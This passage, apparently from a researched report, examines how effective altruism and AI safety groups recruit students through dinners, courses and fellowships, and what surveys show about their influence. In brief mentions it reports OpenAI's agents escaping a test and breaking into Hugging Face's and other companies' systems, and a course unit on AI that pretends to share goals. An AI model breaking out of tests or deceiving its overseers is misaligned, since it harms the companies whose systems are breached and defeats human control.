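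Officials took up the attacks publicly after Coxon's resignation. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruism of trying to "strong arm" the military into submission. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for some purposes, so the Pentagon had a quarrel with the company that had little to do with the risk of human extinction. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*).

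Later that month a memo circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The memo accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", claims that it "built the AI-doom pipeline", and names both Amodeis among the network's builders. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies regarded Dario Amodei as an easy target because of his politics. Nolan and Forlini see a wider effort to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. That reading fits the timing. If it is right, officials also had a motive to exaggerate the movement's power, since a small sect is easier to attack than a worry most voters share.

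The movement has critics in both parties. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The Economist took a middle position in an editorial, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. It credits effective altruists with foreseeing AI's rapid progress but warns that their calculations lead to odd conclusions. It also argues that they created competition by helping to start OpenAI and then Anthropic, and so probably sped AI up. If so, that counts against the view that the movement is strangling the industry.

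Peter Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), he asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can be against effectiveness. He cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, and notes that Turing warned in the 1950s of machines overtaking people. Turing's warning answers the charge that effective altruists invented the fear of AI, but not the charge that they spent heavily to spread it.

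Others in the movement barely dispute its influence. Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in the story Khaleej Times carried, that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread, and that the attention was a chance to explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said the movement had become large enough that "it's actually really influencing the world, and that's getting noticed".

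## How university groups recruit and teach, from their own documents

Barnes and Cotra, who both appear on the critics' maps of Washington, had started student groups. Such groups recruit openly. Organisers post the times of free dinners, the topics of their courses and sometimes the pay for running them, so outsiders can see what the groups offer students, but not how many students change their minds.

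### From free pizza to a job

University groups usually start recruiting with free food. At the first general meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism club, students ate pizza while the president, Hazem Hassan, explained why good intentions are not enough. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 article in the Penn student magazine *34th Street*, recounts his example. In 2013, training a guide dog for one blind American cost about $40,000, while surgery in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20, so the money for one dog would cover 2,000 operations. This is effective altruism in its original form, which does not involve AI.

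AI safety groups begin their pitch to students with AI. In September 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, emailed the university's mailing lists about a student-led, for-credit seminar. He offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. According to a Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023, Mukobi wrote that AI with human values could free the world from disease and poverty, and that failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". The email didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism.

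The next step after the food is a reading course. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit with an office in San Francisco. Its entry course, *AGI Strategy*, is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) In each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material on Zoom with about eight others. The student group MIT AI Alignment runs a lighter course, with eight weekly meetings and no set work between them.

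Maya, a hypothetical second-year computer science student at Stanford, could follow the whole path. She comes to the effective altruism group's dinner for the pizza.

| Step | Example | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free dinner | Stanford's effective altruism group, 13 October 2026 | One evening | Free pizza and boba |
| Reading course | BlueDot's AGI Strategy | 25 hours | Free |
| Retreat | Workshop on existential risk | Three days | Host pays expenses |
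| Technical course | BlueDot's Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | Free |
| First project | BlueDot's project sprint, with a weekly mentor | 30 hours | Free |
| Career advice | Call with 80,000 Hours | One conversation | Free |
| Research programme | MATS | A few months | Stipend |
| Job | METR, Anthropic or the AI Security Institute | Full-time | Salary |

The three BlueDot courses total 85 hours, about two working weeks. The retreat in the table resembles those the Global Challenges Project ran for students in 2023. Maya might instead go to Effective Altruism Global, the conference where Matt Clifford recruited for the British government. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, is the first step at which Maya is paid to work on AI safety.

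80,000 Hours, the careers service, gives free one-to-one advice and runs a job board. In 2025 it decided to focus on the risks of very advanced AI. A student who asks it how to do good with a career is now likely to hear a lot about AI, even if they came to the movement through an interest in malaria or animal welfare.

The courses also point students towards careers. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, an outline of its entry course from spring 2026, allots 2 hours 45 minutes of the final unit to choosing a focus, studying one area in depth and making a plan. The last week of MIT's course covers careers.

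BlueDot names 25 places where its former participants work. They include NATO and the United Nations, as well as Coefficient Giving, the Horizon Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so someone who finishes the course may later choose grants or advise a senator. The list doesn't show that the course got anyone a job, since BlueDot designed the course partly for experienced professionals, and some of them may already have had their jobs when they took it.

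Some programmes reach students before university. The Atlas Fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, selected 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants in 2022. Fellows spent 12 days in Berkeley and could receive scholarships of up to $50,000. The Non-Trivial Fellowship, also for school students, awards between $2,000 and $10,000. One Atlas fellow, Evan Osgood, told 34th Street Magazine that a presentation by AI safety researchers had convinced him that AI safety was a serious problem. He now studies attacks on language models at Penn.

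### Why AI safety groups split off

Students used to hear about AI risk through effective altruism groups. In the year and a half to July 2023, separate AI safety groups appeared on about 20 American and European campuses, including Harvard, MIT, Columbia and Georgia Tech. Harvard's is now called the AI Safety Student Team. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub and the Oxford AI Safety Initiative play the same role in Britain.

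Mukobi's group, Stanford AI Alignment, grew out of the effective altruism movement but kept its distance from it. He cared mainly about animal welfare when he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. In summer 2022 he announced the group in a blog post that illustrated its recruitment plan with a drawing of a tree. The soil was a broad group of students, and the roots were the most promising of them, whom the organisers would "funnel" up into the trunk, the pipeline into AI safety work.

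He also planned for "reputational hazards", since some people considered the field disreputable. The group would favour students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", presumably meaning those who didn't share its concerns. This kept away the people best able to tell students where the arguments were weak, though it may have been sensible publicity for a new club.

Effective altruism was a risk to Stanford AI Alignment's reputation, and a bigger one after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In 2023 the group stopped giving away *Superintelligence* after an old message by Bostrom about race and intelligence became public. But Mukobi had announced the group before FTX failed and before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither event can explain why he founded it. Both probably gave organisers elsewhere more reason to found similar groups.

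There were practical reasons too. A student who wants to study neural networks can join an AI safety group without having to care about diseases like trachoma or feel pressure to give away a tenth of their income. Open Philanthropy had also started a fellowship that paid the leaders of many of these groups.

Some effective altruism groups suffered as a result. When Hassan arrived at Penn and joined the old club's online workspace, he found nobody there. By 2024 its organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hassan, who revived the club, had planned to become an entrepreneur and donate his income, but is now also considering AI safety. He was influenced by a forecasting study in which even the sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of killing more than half of humanity.

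The split makes the movement's influence on students harder to measure. Students who join an AI safety group may never call themselves effective altruists, even if an effective altruist founded the group and the movement's largest donor pays its leader.

Some Stanford students were worried about AI before Open Philanthropy paid anyone there to teach the subject. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who studies nuclear war and climate change, helped design a first-year class on preventing human extinction with the epidemiologist Steve Luby. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about AI destroying humanity. They may have picked up the idea from the movement's campus club or from the internet. Open Philanthropy later gave Edwards and Luby more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which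 sponsors a student group.

### What the courses ask students to read

The main reading lists derive from a course on AI safety that the University of Cambridge's effective altruism group began running in 2021. Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the course's reading list, and people from the programme founded BlueDot the next year. By 2023 the curriculum was called AI Safety Fundamentals, and student groups elsewhere could use it. MIT's group still uses that name.

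BlueDot Impact's readings on what could go wrong are the best place to look for a bias. In early 2026, its *Unit 3*, on "pathways to harm", had five readings, plus one in an optional path on the concentration of power. *Unit 5*, on defences, had three more. MIT's *Week 4*, on threats, opens with three core readings. The table sorts these twelve different readings by the subjects in their titles.

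| Subject | BlueDot | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| People losing control to AI, or AI catastrophe in general | 5 | 3 |
| People using AI to seize power or cause a disaster | 4 | 0 |
| Arguments that the danger is exaggerated | 0 | 0 |
| Bias, everyday surveillance or exploitation of workers | 0 | 0 |

The first row includes Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an 80,000 Hours video summarizing Kokotajlo's forecast of AI disaster, and a text on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work, without a sudden attack. MIT's three are introductions to two of Bostrom's ideas, followed by the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. Only one title presents a danger as an open question: *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* An optional BlueDot reading covers AI-powered cyberattacks, a harm that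 is already happening.

The count covers a unit on threats, so it doesn't fairly represent a whole course, but the outlines of the full courses have the same emphasis. In spring 2026 BlueDot's students could choose among four dangers to study in detail: concentrated power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Discrimination by algorithms, the main concern of many AI ethics researchers, was not among them.

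BlueDot Impact changed its *AGI Strategy* course after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July. The newer outline has lessons on the incident, on pacing AI development and on authoritarianism. It also has one called "Examining the objections", out of 18 topics in the first four units. Students now hear the other side, but only after most of the case for alarm, because that lesson comes near the end of the fourth unit, after the unit on harm.

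MIT AI Alignment's course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), is more technical. It begins with how fast AI is improving, then spends two weeks on why AI might not do what people want. The first covers developers who specify the wrong goal, and the second covers systems that learn a different goal from the one intended or only pretend to share it. Later weeks cover threats, ways to monitor AI, ways to look inside it, and law, but no week is set aside for critics. The week on law includes tort law, which lets people sue for harm they have suffered, so present harms may come up there.

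MIT's week on threats has two aims. Students should be able to explain the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, which holds that most goals give a system reasons to seek power. They should also be able to explain why these ideas "are central to concerns about advanced AI systems". Neither aim requires students to learn any objections to these ideas.

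AI safety courses have weaker grounds than epidemiology courses for taking their subject for granted, because epidemiologists agree that epidemics happen, while experts such as Yann LeCun reject the idea that AI threatens human survival. Organisers could still argue that every specialist course does this. Most people also choose these courses deliberately, and BlueDot addresses its entry course to those who already doubt that the companies building AGI "have a serious plan for making it go well". A reading list that omits sceptics of AI risk therefore probably does more to strengthen students' existing views than to create them.

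BlueDot's advertisement also quotes four well-known people warning about AI. One is David Sacks, the critic of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", whom the page quotes as calling AGI "a potential successor species" to humans. His example shows that someone can share the movement's central worry about AI and still dislike the movement.

### Who pays the organisers

In 2023, student leaders could earn up to $80,000 a year from Open Philanthropy's university fellowship, according to the Anchorage Daily News article. The fellowship also allowed up to $14,500 for health insurance and $100,000 for running the group, for a maximum of $194,500 a year. About 100 students had completed Stanford AI Alignment's discussion courses by that July. At the maximum, a group with that many graduates would have spent just under $2,000 on each. A student who organised part-time would presumably have received much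 less.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also supports groups. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's group, told 34th Street Magazine that the Centre gave the club "a bunch of grant money" and put her in touch with mentors. She found it hard to introduce the movement's ideas without implying that students should choose their careers based on them, and she resigned because she felt like an instrument.

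Donors also fund courses that are free to students. When BlueDot Impact had trained just over 5,000 people, it said it had raised $35 million since 2022. That comes to about $7,000 per person trained, though it had probably not spent all the money, and some of it went to other work. BlueDot says it has now trained 12,000 people. Its governance course used to take 25 hours, but the current version, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40, spread over six units.

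### The autumn 2026 recruitment drive

In summer 2026 the movement began its most visible attempt to recruit students since FTX's collapse. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, appealed for volunteers to host effective altruism meetups at universities. He said the need was urgent because AGI might arrive soon, and because newly rich AI workers were giving the movement more money than it could use well without more talented, motivated people who shared its values.

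Volunteer hosts didn't have to be students. They only had to name a time and place and turn up with a sign. Alexander asked existing groups to keep any recruitment pitch to five minutes and warned against making newcomers sit through a presentation on expected value. AI safety groups could take part, but he said he might choose an explicitly effective altruist meetup over theirs.

The final list in Astral Codex Ten had 79 university meetups in 15 countries. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles could eat free falafel on 28 September, and Stanford's group offered pizza and boba two weeks later. The entry for the California Institute of Technology reads "Let's revive EA at Caltech!", which suggests that Penn's was not the only club to have lapsed.

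Alexander guessed that each meetup would attract between zero and fifty people. Even if all 79 had drawn fifty, the total would have been under 4,000. A listed meetup might be a large established club or one person with a sign, so the drive is better evidence of the movement's ambitions than of its size.

The Network for EA Support and Training (Nest), which works to start effective altruism groups at a long list of American colleges, helped to pay for it. Nest offered hosts at those colleges advice and reimbursement for pizza, drinks and name tags. This is much less than an $80,000 fellowship, and students who volunteer on these terms are unlikely to be doing it for the money.

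### Irreplaceable and the October walkouts

A separate campaign, Irreplaceable, was recruiting paid organisers on campuses at the same time. It launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile article, reports that the campaign offered organisers $2,000 a week to look after about a dozen campuses each and help coordinate student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Over a full year that would be $104,000, more than the top rate of Open Philanthropy's 2023 fellowship, although the campaign may not have needed organisers for that long.

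Irreplaceable wants the public to decide how AI is used and to share in the profits, and it wants to prevent the development of AI that poses an existential risk. It calls these demands a say, a stake and a slowdown. Its *Our Plan* aims for binding federal rules by 1 January 2030 and seeks to turn the anger people already feel about data centres, electricity bills and layoffs into political power. Stanford AI Alignment instead drew students in with the prospect of extinction.

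The walkouts took place on Tuesday 20 October, on a smaller scale than planned. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, a summary of a France 24 report, puts the protests in more than 50 cities. Some were community events not tied to a college, so the number of campuses may have been lower. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* gives more than 50 campuses, but that was Irreplaceable's own forecast.

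Students and teachers who joined the protests spoke mostly about problems that affected them directly. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describes a student organiser at the Colorado School of Mines worried about cheating, the environment and computer scientists' job prospects. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* reports that students concentrated on AI surveillance, and that one complained about software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter sees them. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that a teachers' union leader at the Massachusetts State House wanted "educators, not ed-tech", though an organiser there mentioned safety alongside jobs and privacy.

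Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes seven people, five of whom work or have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the quotations concern loss of control or human extinction. The page also lists 22 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and Public Citizen. Most of them campaign chiefly on other issues, so if effective altruists were behind the walkouts, they had formed a coalition with groups that mostly had different priorities.

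It is unclear whether they were behind them. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for Irreplaceable, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and Protos cites the founder of an AI safety fellowship who described the campaign as originating there. Ornstein's job is a solid tie to the center, but the money is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy made its final grant to the center in 2023, so past grants to the center can't show who is paying Irreplaceable's organisers now.

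Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) names a local group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, as sponsor of the Boston event and Irreplaceable as sponsor of the national one. Protos quotes a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. Paying organisers doesn't prove that, since unions and climate groups do it too, and nobody has shown that Irreplaceable paid students to walk out. The better complaint is that Irreplaceable asks the public to take control of AI away from a few rich people without disclosing its own donors.

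## What surveys show about the students who join

The main source on the students who join is the effective altruism movement's own survey, which goes back to 2014. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and donors, conducts it. Its *EA Survey 2024*, the latest wave with published results, had 2,078 respondents. Students of all kinds made up 23.3 per cent of the sample, but the undergraduates whom campus groups try to recruit made up only 9.4 per cent, or fewer than 200 people.

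### Who answers the movement's survey

Rethink Priorities invited anyone engaged with the movement, "however loosely", to take its survey through an open link. About 29 per cent of respondents came through an email sent to them directly, 18.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours and 14.6 per cent from Astral Codex Ten. How respondents were recruited affected the results. When the analysts excluded everyone referred by 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of effective altruism there fell from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent.

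Nobody can fully correct for this, because there is no membership roll to compare the sample with. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* adds that response rates probably differ between groups. The analysts suspect that less engaged members are the most likely to be missing. The 2024 sample was also about 40 per cent smaller than the 2022 sample, so any change between them may only reflect who stopped answering.

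| Respondents | 2024 | Earlier wave |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.8% | 75.9% (2014) |
| White | 75% | 88.5% (2017) |
| Average age | 32.4 | 27.4 (2014) |
| In full-time work | 56.7% | 48.6% (2020) |
| Undergraduates | 9.4% | 17.7% (2020) |

Women made up 26.3 per cent of the 2024 sample. Seventy per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 per cent on the right. Almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and Oxford was named most often.

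Nolan and Forlini cite the figures for politics, sex and age correctly, but they credit the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, which only published the results. The average age of 32.4 is for people now in the movement, and we can infer little from it about the people a campus group recruits. Respondents remembered first getting involved at a median age of 24. Among recent joiners the average was about 28, well past the age of a typical undergraduate.

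### The part university groups played

Only about 8 per cent of respondents first heard of effective altruism from a local or university group, up from 3 per cent in 2015. Friends, relatives and other personal contacts introduced 17.9 per cent, down from 22.6 per cent in the *EA Survey 2022*. 80,000 Hours came next with 15.8 per cent and had introduced almost a quarter of the newest members. Because 80,000 Hours has turned to AI, more newcomers will probably discover the movement through that subject.

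Groups seem to matter more after the first contact. Asked what had been important in getting them involved, with several answers allowed, 30.6 per cent of respondents chose a group. The figure was 40.5 per cent among highly engaged members and 19 per cent among the rest. This could be because a good group makes people more committed, or because committed people keep going to meetings. The percentages also combine campus and city groups, so the share for university groups alone must be lower.

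The analysts also read 1,196 written answers to see whether the movement had sought people out. It had in 31 per cent of cases, for example through an advertisement or a group's event. In another 24 per cent, people had found something the movement made, such as a book or website, without anyone promoting it to them. The other 45 per cent had heard of it some other way, often from a friend. So recruitment drives can't account for most of the people in the sample, though they may have drawn in some of the friends who told them.

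### How members rank AI

In 2015 global health and poverty was clearly the favourite cause. By 2024 AI had caught up. Thirty-five per cent of respondents called AI the top priority and 30 per cent said so of global health, while about 70 per cent put each at or near the top. (Respondents rated every cause separately, so they could give several the highest rating.)

When the survey asked how the movement should divide its resources, the average answer gave about 37 per cent to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes, including global catastrophes, and 24 per cent to animals. Answers differed widely by engagement. Highly engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to people in the near term, while less engaged members gave 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent to people in the near term. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*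 reports a similar pattern in the 2022 wave, when 47 per cent of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13 per cent only to a near-term one.

Engagement predicted people's priorities better than anything else the analysts tested, including age and student status. Students gave slightly less to near-term help for people, but the difference was marginal.

Some members come to care more about AI the longer they stay, which may explain part of the split. In an analysis of an earlier wave, about 60 per cent of longtermists said they had previously favoured another cause. But people who find the talk of AI off-putting may also drift away, which would produce the same split without changing anyone's mind. Linking people's answers across waves would help to separate the two explanations, but Rethink Priorities can't do this for most respondents. In the 2024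 data, it could not find about three-quarters of the respondents who had placed themselves on the left or in the centre in 2022.

The ratings measure where people think resources should go, not how much they fear AI. A member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent could rank AI first as readily as one who puts it at 50 per cent.

### What their classmates think

The movement's survey has no comparison group of ordinary students. An instructor in global politics at an urban American public university has provided a rough substitute, based on students' written comments and class discussions in spring and summer 2026. These students were frightened of AI, mostly for economic reasons. At least a plurality expected it to take the jobs they hoped for by the time they graduated. They liked the idea of a pause, but they wanted companies to slow the use of AI so that people could adjust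 their careers. AI safety campaigners, by contrast, mainly want to slow the development of more powerful systems.

Few of them worried about AI escaping human control. They saw chatbots as a mature technology that had improved little in three years. Bostrom's paperclip machine interested them, but most thought a system clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would also understand what its owners had meant. None of the summer students had heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. When the instructor described it, they were unimpressed, since OpenAI had told a model to hack.

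This is one teacher's summary of students who had already read about AI risk, some of whom had chosen to attend a day-long workshop on AI. Another instructor, who taught the subject at a state university the same year, found that the arguments about extinction convinced some students and left many sceptical. Still, the students' worries are much closer to those voiced at the October walkouts than to those in BlueDot's reading list.

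The general public may be more receptive than these classes were to the idea that AI could cause extinction. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If students hold similar views, many are already worried when they join an AI safety group, so their worry isn't evidence that the group persuaded them.

### What programmes know about their graduates

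The most informative follow-up is of the 2022 AI safety course that Cambridge's effective altruism group ran, because it includes a baseline. The organisers received 450 applications and offered 342 places. They judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when accepted. Two years later, using a survey and public profiles, they counted 123 (36 per cent) working on it.

The course's effect was probably smaller than it looks, because 85 of the 105 newcomers had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The organisers, by then at BlueDot, believed that most of the other 20 would not be in AI safety without the course. By their estimate, the course changed the career direction of at most 6 per cent of the people it accepted, though it may have helped many others enter the field sooner. ChatGPT also came out during those two years, and the field had far more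 jobs by the end. The organisers did not report what happened to the 108 applicants without an offer.

BlueDot Impact currently advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that BlueDot does not define such a role, give the number of graduates or explain its method.

Research programmes report higher figures. In 2024 MATS reported that 49 per cent of the alumni who answered its survey were working on alignment or control, and that another 29 per cent were doing such research independently. Only 46 per cent of alumni answered, so the share of all alumni doing this work could have been anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent, depending on what the others were doing. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, the share working at AI safety organisations ranged from half to more than 80 per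 cent, depending on the cohort. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyses the replies, warns that engaged alumni were much more likely to take part.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (Clay) avoids the problem of missing survey replies by using the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay found that about 80 per cent of them are now in AI safety, but made the count quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and describes it as a rough guide. Even if the figure is accurate, the fellowships may not be the reason for it, because places are competitive and the people who win them were probably heading for the field already. In the MATS survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend.

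Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked 17 programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and the Horizon fellowship. Two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else. ML4Good responded by publishing its own assessment and said it would aim to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort.

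Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to speed talented people into AI safety careers, whether or not they would have got there eventually. That is a reasonable aim, but testing whether the programme achieves it also requires comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find a first job.

Coefficient Giving has more data than it publishes. A member of its staff writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the funder's surveys and conversations suggest past programmes had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. Those people are well placed to say what helped them, but their answers don't represent students who heard the same arguments and went into other work.

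### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people finish a course and 30 of them take AI safety jobs. Of 100 similar applicants whom the course turned away, 20 also take such jobs. The course then seems to have raised the share by 10 percentage points, because about 20 of the 30 would probably have taken such jobs anyway.

That holds only if the two groups were alike. Organisers try to pick the most motivated and able applicants, so perhaps 28 of the graduates would have found AI safety jobs without the course. The comparison would still show a difference of 10 points, but the course's true effect would be two points.

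Missing replies can distort the result just as badly. Suppose the groups are alike, with 100 people in each, and 30 graduates and 20 rejected applicants have AI safety jobs. Suppose also that people with good news answer more often, so 25 of the 30 graduates with these jobs reply and 25 of the 70 without. Rejected applicants have less reason to help, and 10 of the 20 with jobs reply and 30 of the 80 without. The survey would then show 50% of graduates and 25% of rejected applicants in AI safety jobs, a gap of 25 percentage points instead of 10.

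| Situation | Graduates in AI safety jobs | Rejected applicants in AI safety jobs | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups alike, everyone traced | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Graduates keener from the start | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points | 2 points |
| Groups alike, many replies missing | 25 of 50 | 10 of 40 | 25 points | 10 points |

The comparison can also understate what such courses achieve, because some rejected applicants will take a rival course and may benefit from it.

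Chance can also produce a gap between groups. With 100 people in each group, a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with anything from a slight negative effect to a gain of about 22 points. Reliably detecting a true 10-point effect would take roughly 300 people in each group. Many programmes take a few dozen people at a time, so Thomas-Walters proposes pooling their records. Even a real effect on graduates may add nobody to the field if employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

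### The question no survey has answered

No published survey shows how much a group changes a student's view of AI risk. The movement's survey reaches people after they have joined, and programmes mostly track careers, which are easier to count than changes of mind. The nearest attempt that Thomas-Walters found is a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes in people who attended an effective altruism conference with changes in people who didn't. But a weekend conference differs from a term of weekly meetings, and people still chose whether to attend.

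A better study would survey every applicant to a student course before the organisers choose anyone. Applicants would estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century and rank AI against other problems. The organisers would then admit their clear favourites and draw lots among the borderline applicants. Everyone would answer the same questions at the end of the course and a year later, with payment to encourage replies from those who missed out. Organisers who refused to draw lots could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it.

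Admission scores seem imprecise. In BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, applicants whom the selectors had rated "neutral" made up 25 per cent of the course and 20 per cent of its strongest participants. BlueDot also thought it had probably turned good people away.

Critics of a lottery think it unfair to refuse a strong applicant at random. Restricting the lottery to borderline cases answers most of that objection, but then the study would show nothing about the clear favourites. Someone who has worked with ML4Good objects that a programme runs mostly for its three best participants, who would never be borderline. This matters a good deal for a programme meant to produce a few outstanding researchers, but less for studying how a reading course affects an ordinary student's opinions.

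A student group that offers free dinners has no applicants to reject, but it could email the invitation to a random half of a mailing list and later survey both halves. The list would need to be long, since most people ignore such emails. Kidd objected to a randomised trial at MATS because its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers too long when very powerful AI may be only a few years away. A student group, however, could measure a change of opinion by the end of term.

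## What interviews and fieldwork show about the community

Several researchers have asked people in and around AI safety how they came to think as they do, but nobody has measured how much a student group changes its members' minds. The largest of these studies draws on about sixty interviews, which is enough to show how people in the community reason and what they argue about, but not how many hold each view.

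### One community, studied in four places

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society who was then at Princeton, began studying with four colleagues how fears about AI had spread so quickly. They started with Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, to see who was doing AI safety work. In their 2024 study, they argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Someone can belong to such a community without calling themselves an effective altruist, which is useful because Ahmed had met people who wore the movement's clothing but denied being members.

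The team looked at four places where this community produces and spreads its ideas, one of which was its web forums and careers services. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes people posting research without peer review, and others building on it very quickly because they think the matter is urgent. The careers service 80,000 Hours sorts vacancies by cause, and came to list jobs at Microsoft and in the British government as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. It had argued that plenty of people worked on AI ethics while almost nobody worked on extinction risk. Ahmed thinks funding has since made that argument out of date.

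Members also compare "timelines", their estimates of when AI will match human abilities, and treat a short timeline as a reason to change career now. Ahmed wonders what people who expect this within three to five years will say if it doesn't happen, and complains that nobody asks the field's leading figures what the world loses if they are wrong. That is a fair question for any forecaster. Ahmed also calls the fears speculative, but that has been less true since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems, which forum writers had long discussed as a hypothetical.

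The team also studied research papers, and in a companion study it asked alignment researchers what they do all day and how they know they are making progress. These researchers try to find out what people value, build those values into an AI system and test whether they hold up in many situations. Ahmed finds the goal so loosely defined that successes are hard to identify. The field has produced at least one clear result, the method of training AI on human preferences that made chatbots usable.

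Prize competitions were the last of the four. Open Philanthropy ran one in 2023 for essays that might change its mind about when very powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk. Because it pays people to challenge the beliefs behind its grants, Open Philanthropy is less closed than critics suggest, though it also set the question, awarded the money and would decide whether to act on the answers.

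The research team at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argues that the community's ideas will keep reaching the wider debate about AI because its members now work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

The study's weakness is its lack of a comparison group. The team chose not to examine AI ethics researchers or any other neighbouring field in depth. Economists also circulate papers before review, share a small set of formative books and find jobs through people they know, so some of what the team observed may be true of most young academic fields. The team also wrote as critics. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) describes the journal issue that carried such work. The issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed nevertheless found most interviewees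 earnest, and says many wanted a place to discuss these worries without stigma.

### Acting without credentials

Few of the people who turned effective altruism towards AI had trained in the subject. Taillandier and colleagues studied how they justified advising on it anyway. Their evidence on AI comes from 46 interviews in 2016–2021 with effective altruists, scholars of existential risk and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to change the human condition). The interviewees lived around San Francisco and in Oxford, Cambridge and London. The researchers then did 15 more interviews on AI safety.

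One interviewee said of the movement's founders and Yudkowsky, who had dropped out of high school, "So, everybody is self-taught." The interviewee thought outsiders were right to criticise this, but that members had largely made up for it. Another wondered how far a smart person without training can get by reading.

Effective altruists' usual defence was that the recognised experts had overlooked the question, or that there were none. Karnofsky used this argument when Open Philanthropy took up AI. Interviewees also readily admitted that their numbers were shaky. One, who gave mostly to malaria charities, said the expected values behind longtermism were "kind of like magic numbers". Taillandier and colleagues argue that such admissions did not deter anyone, because the possible benefit seemed so large.

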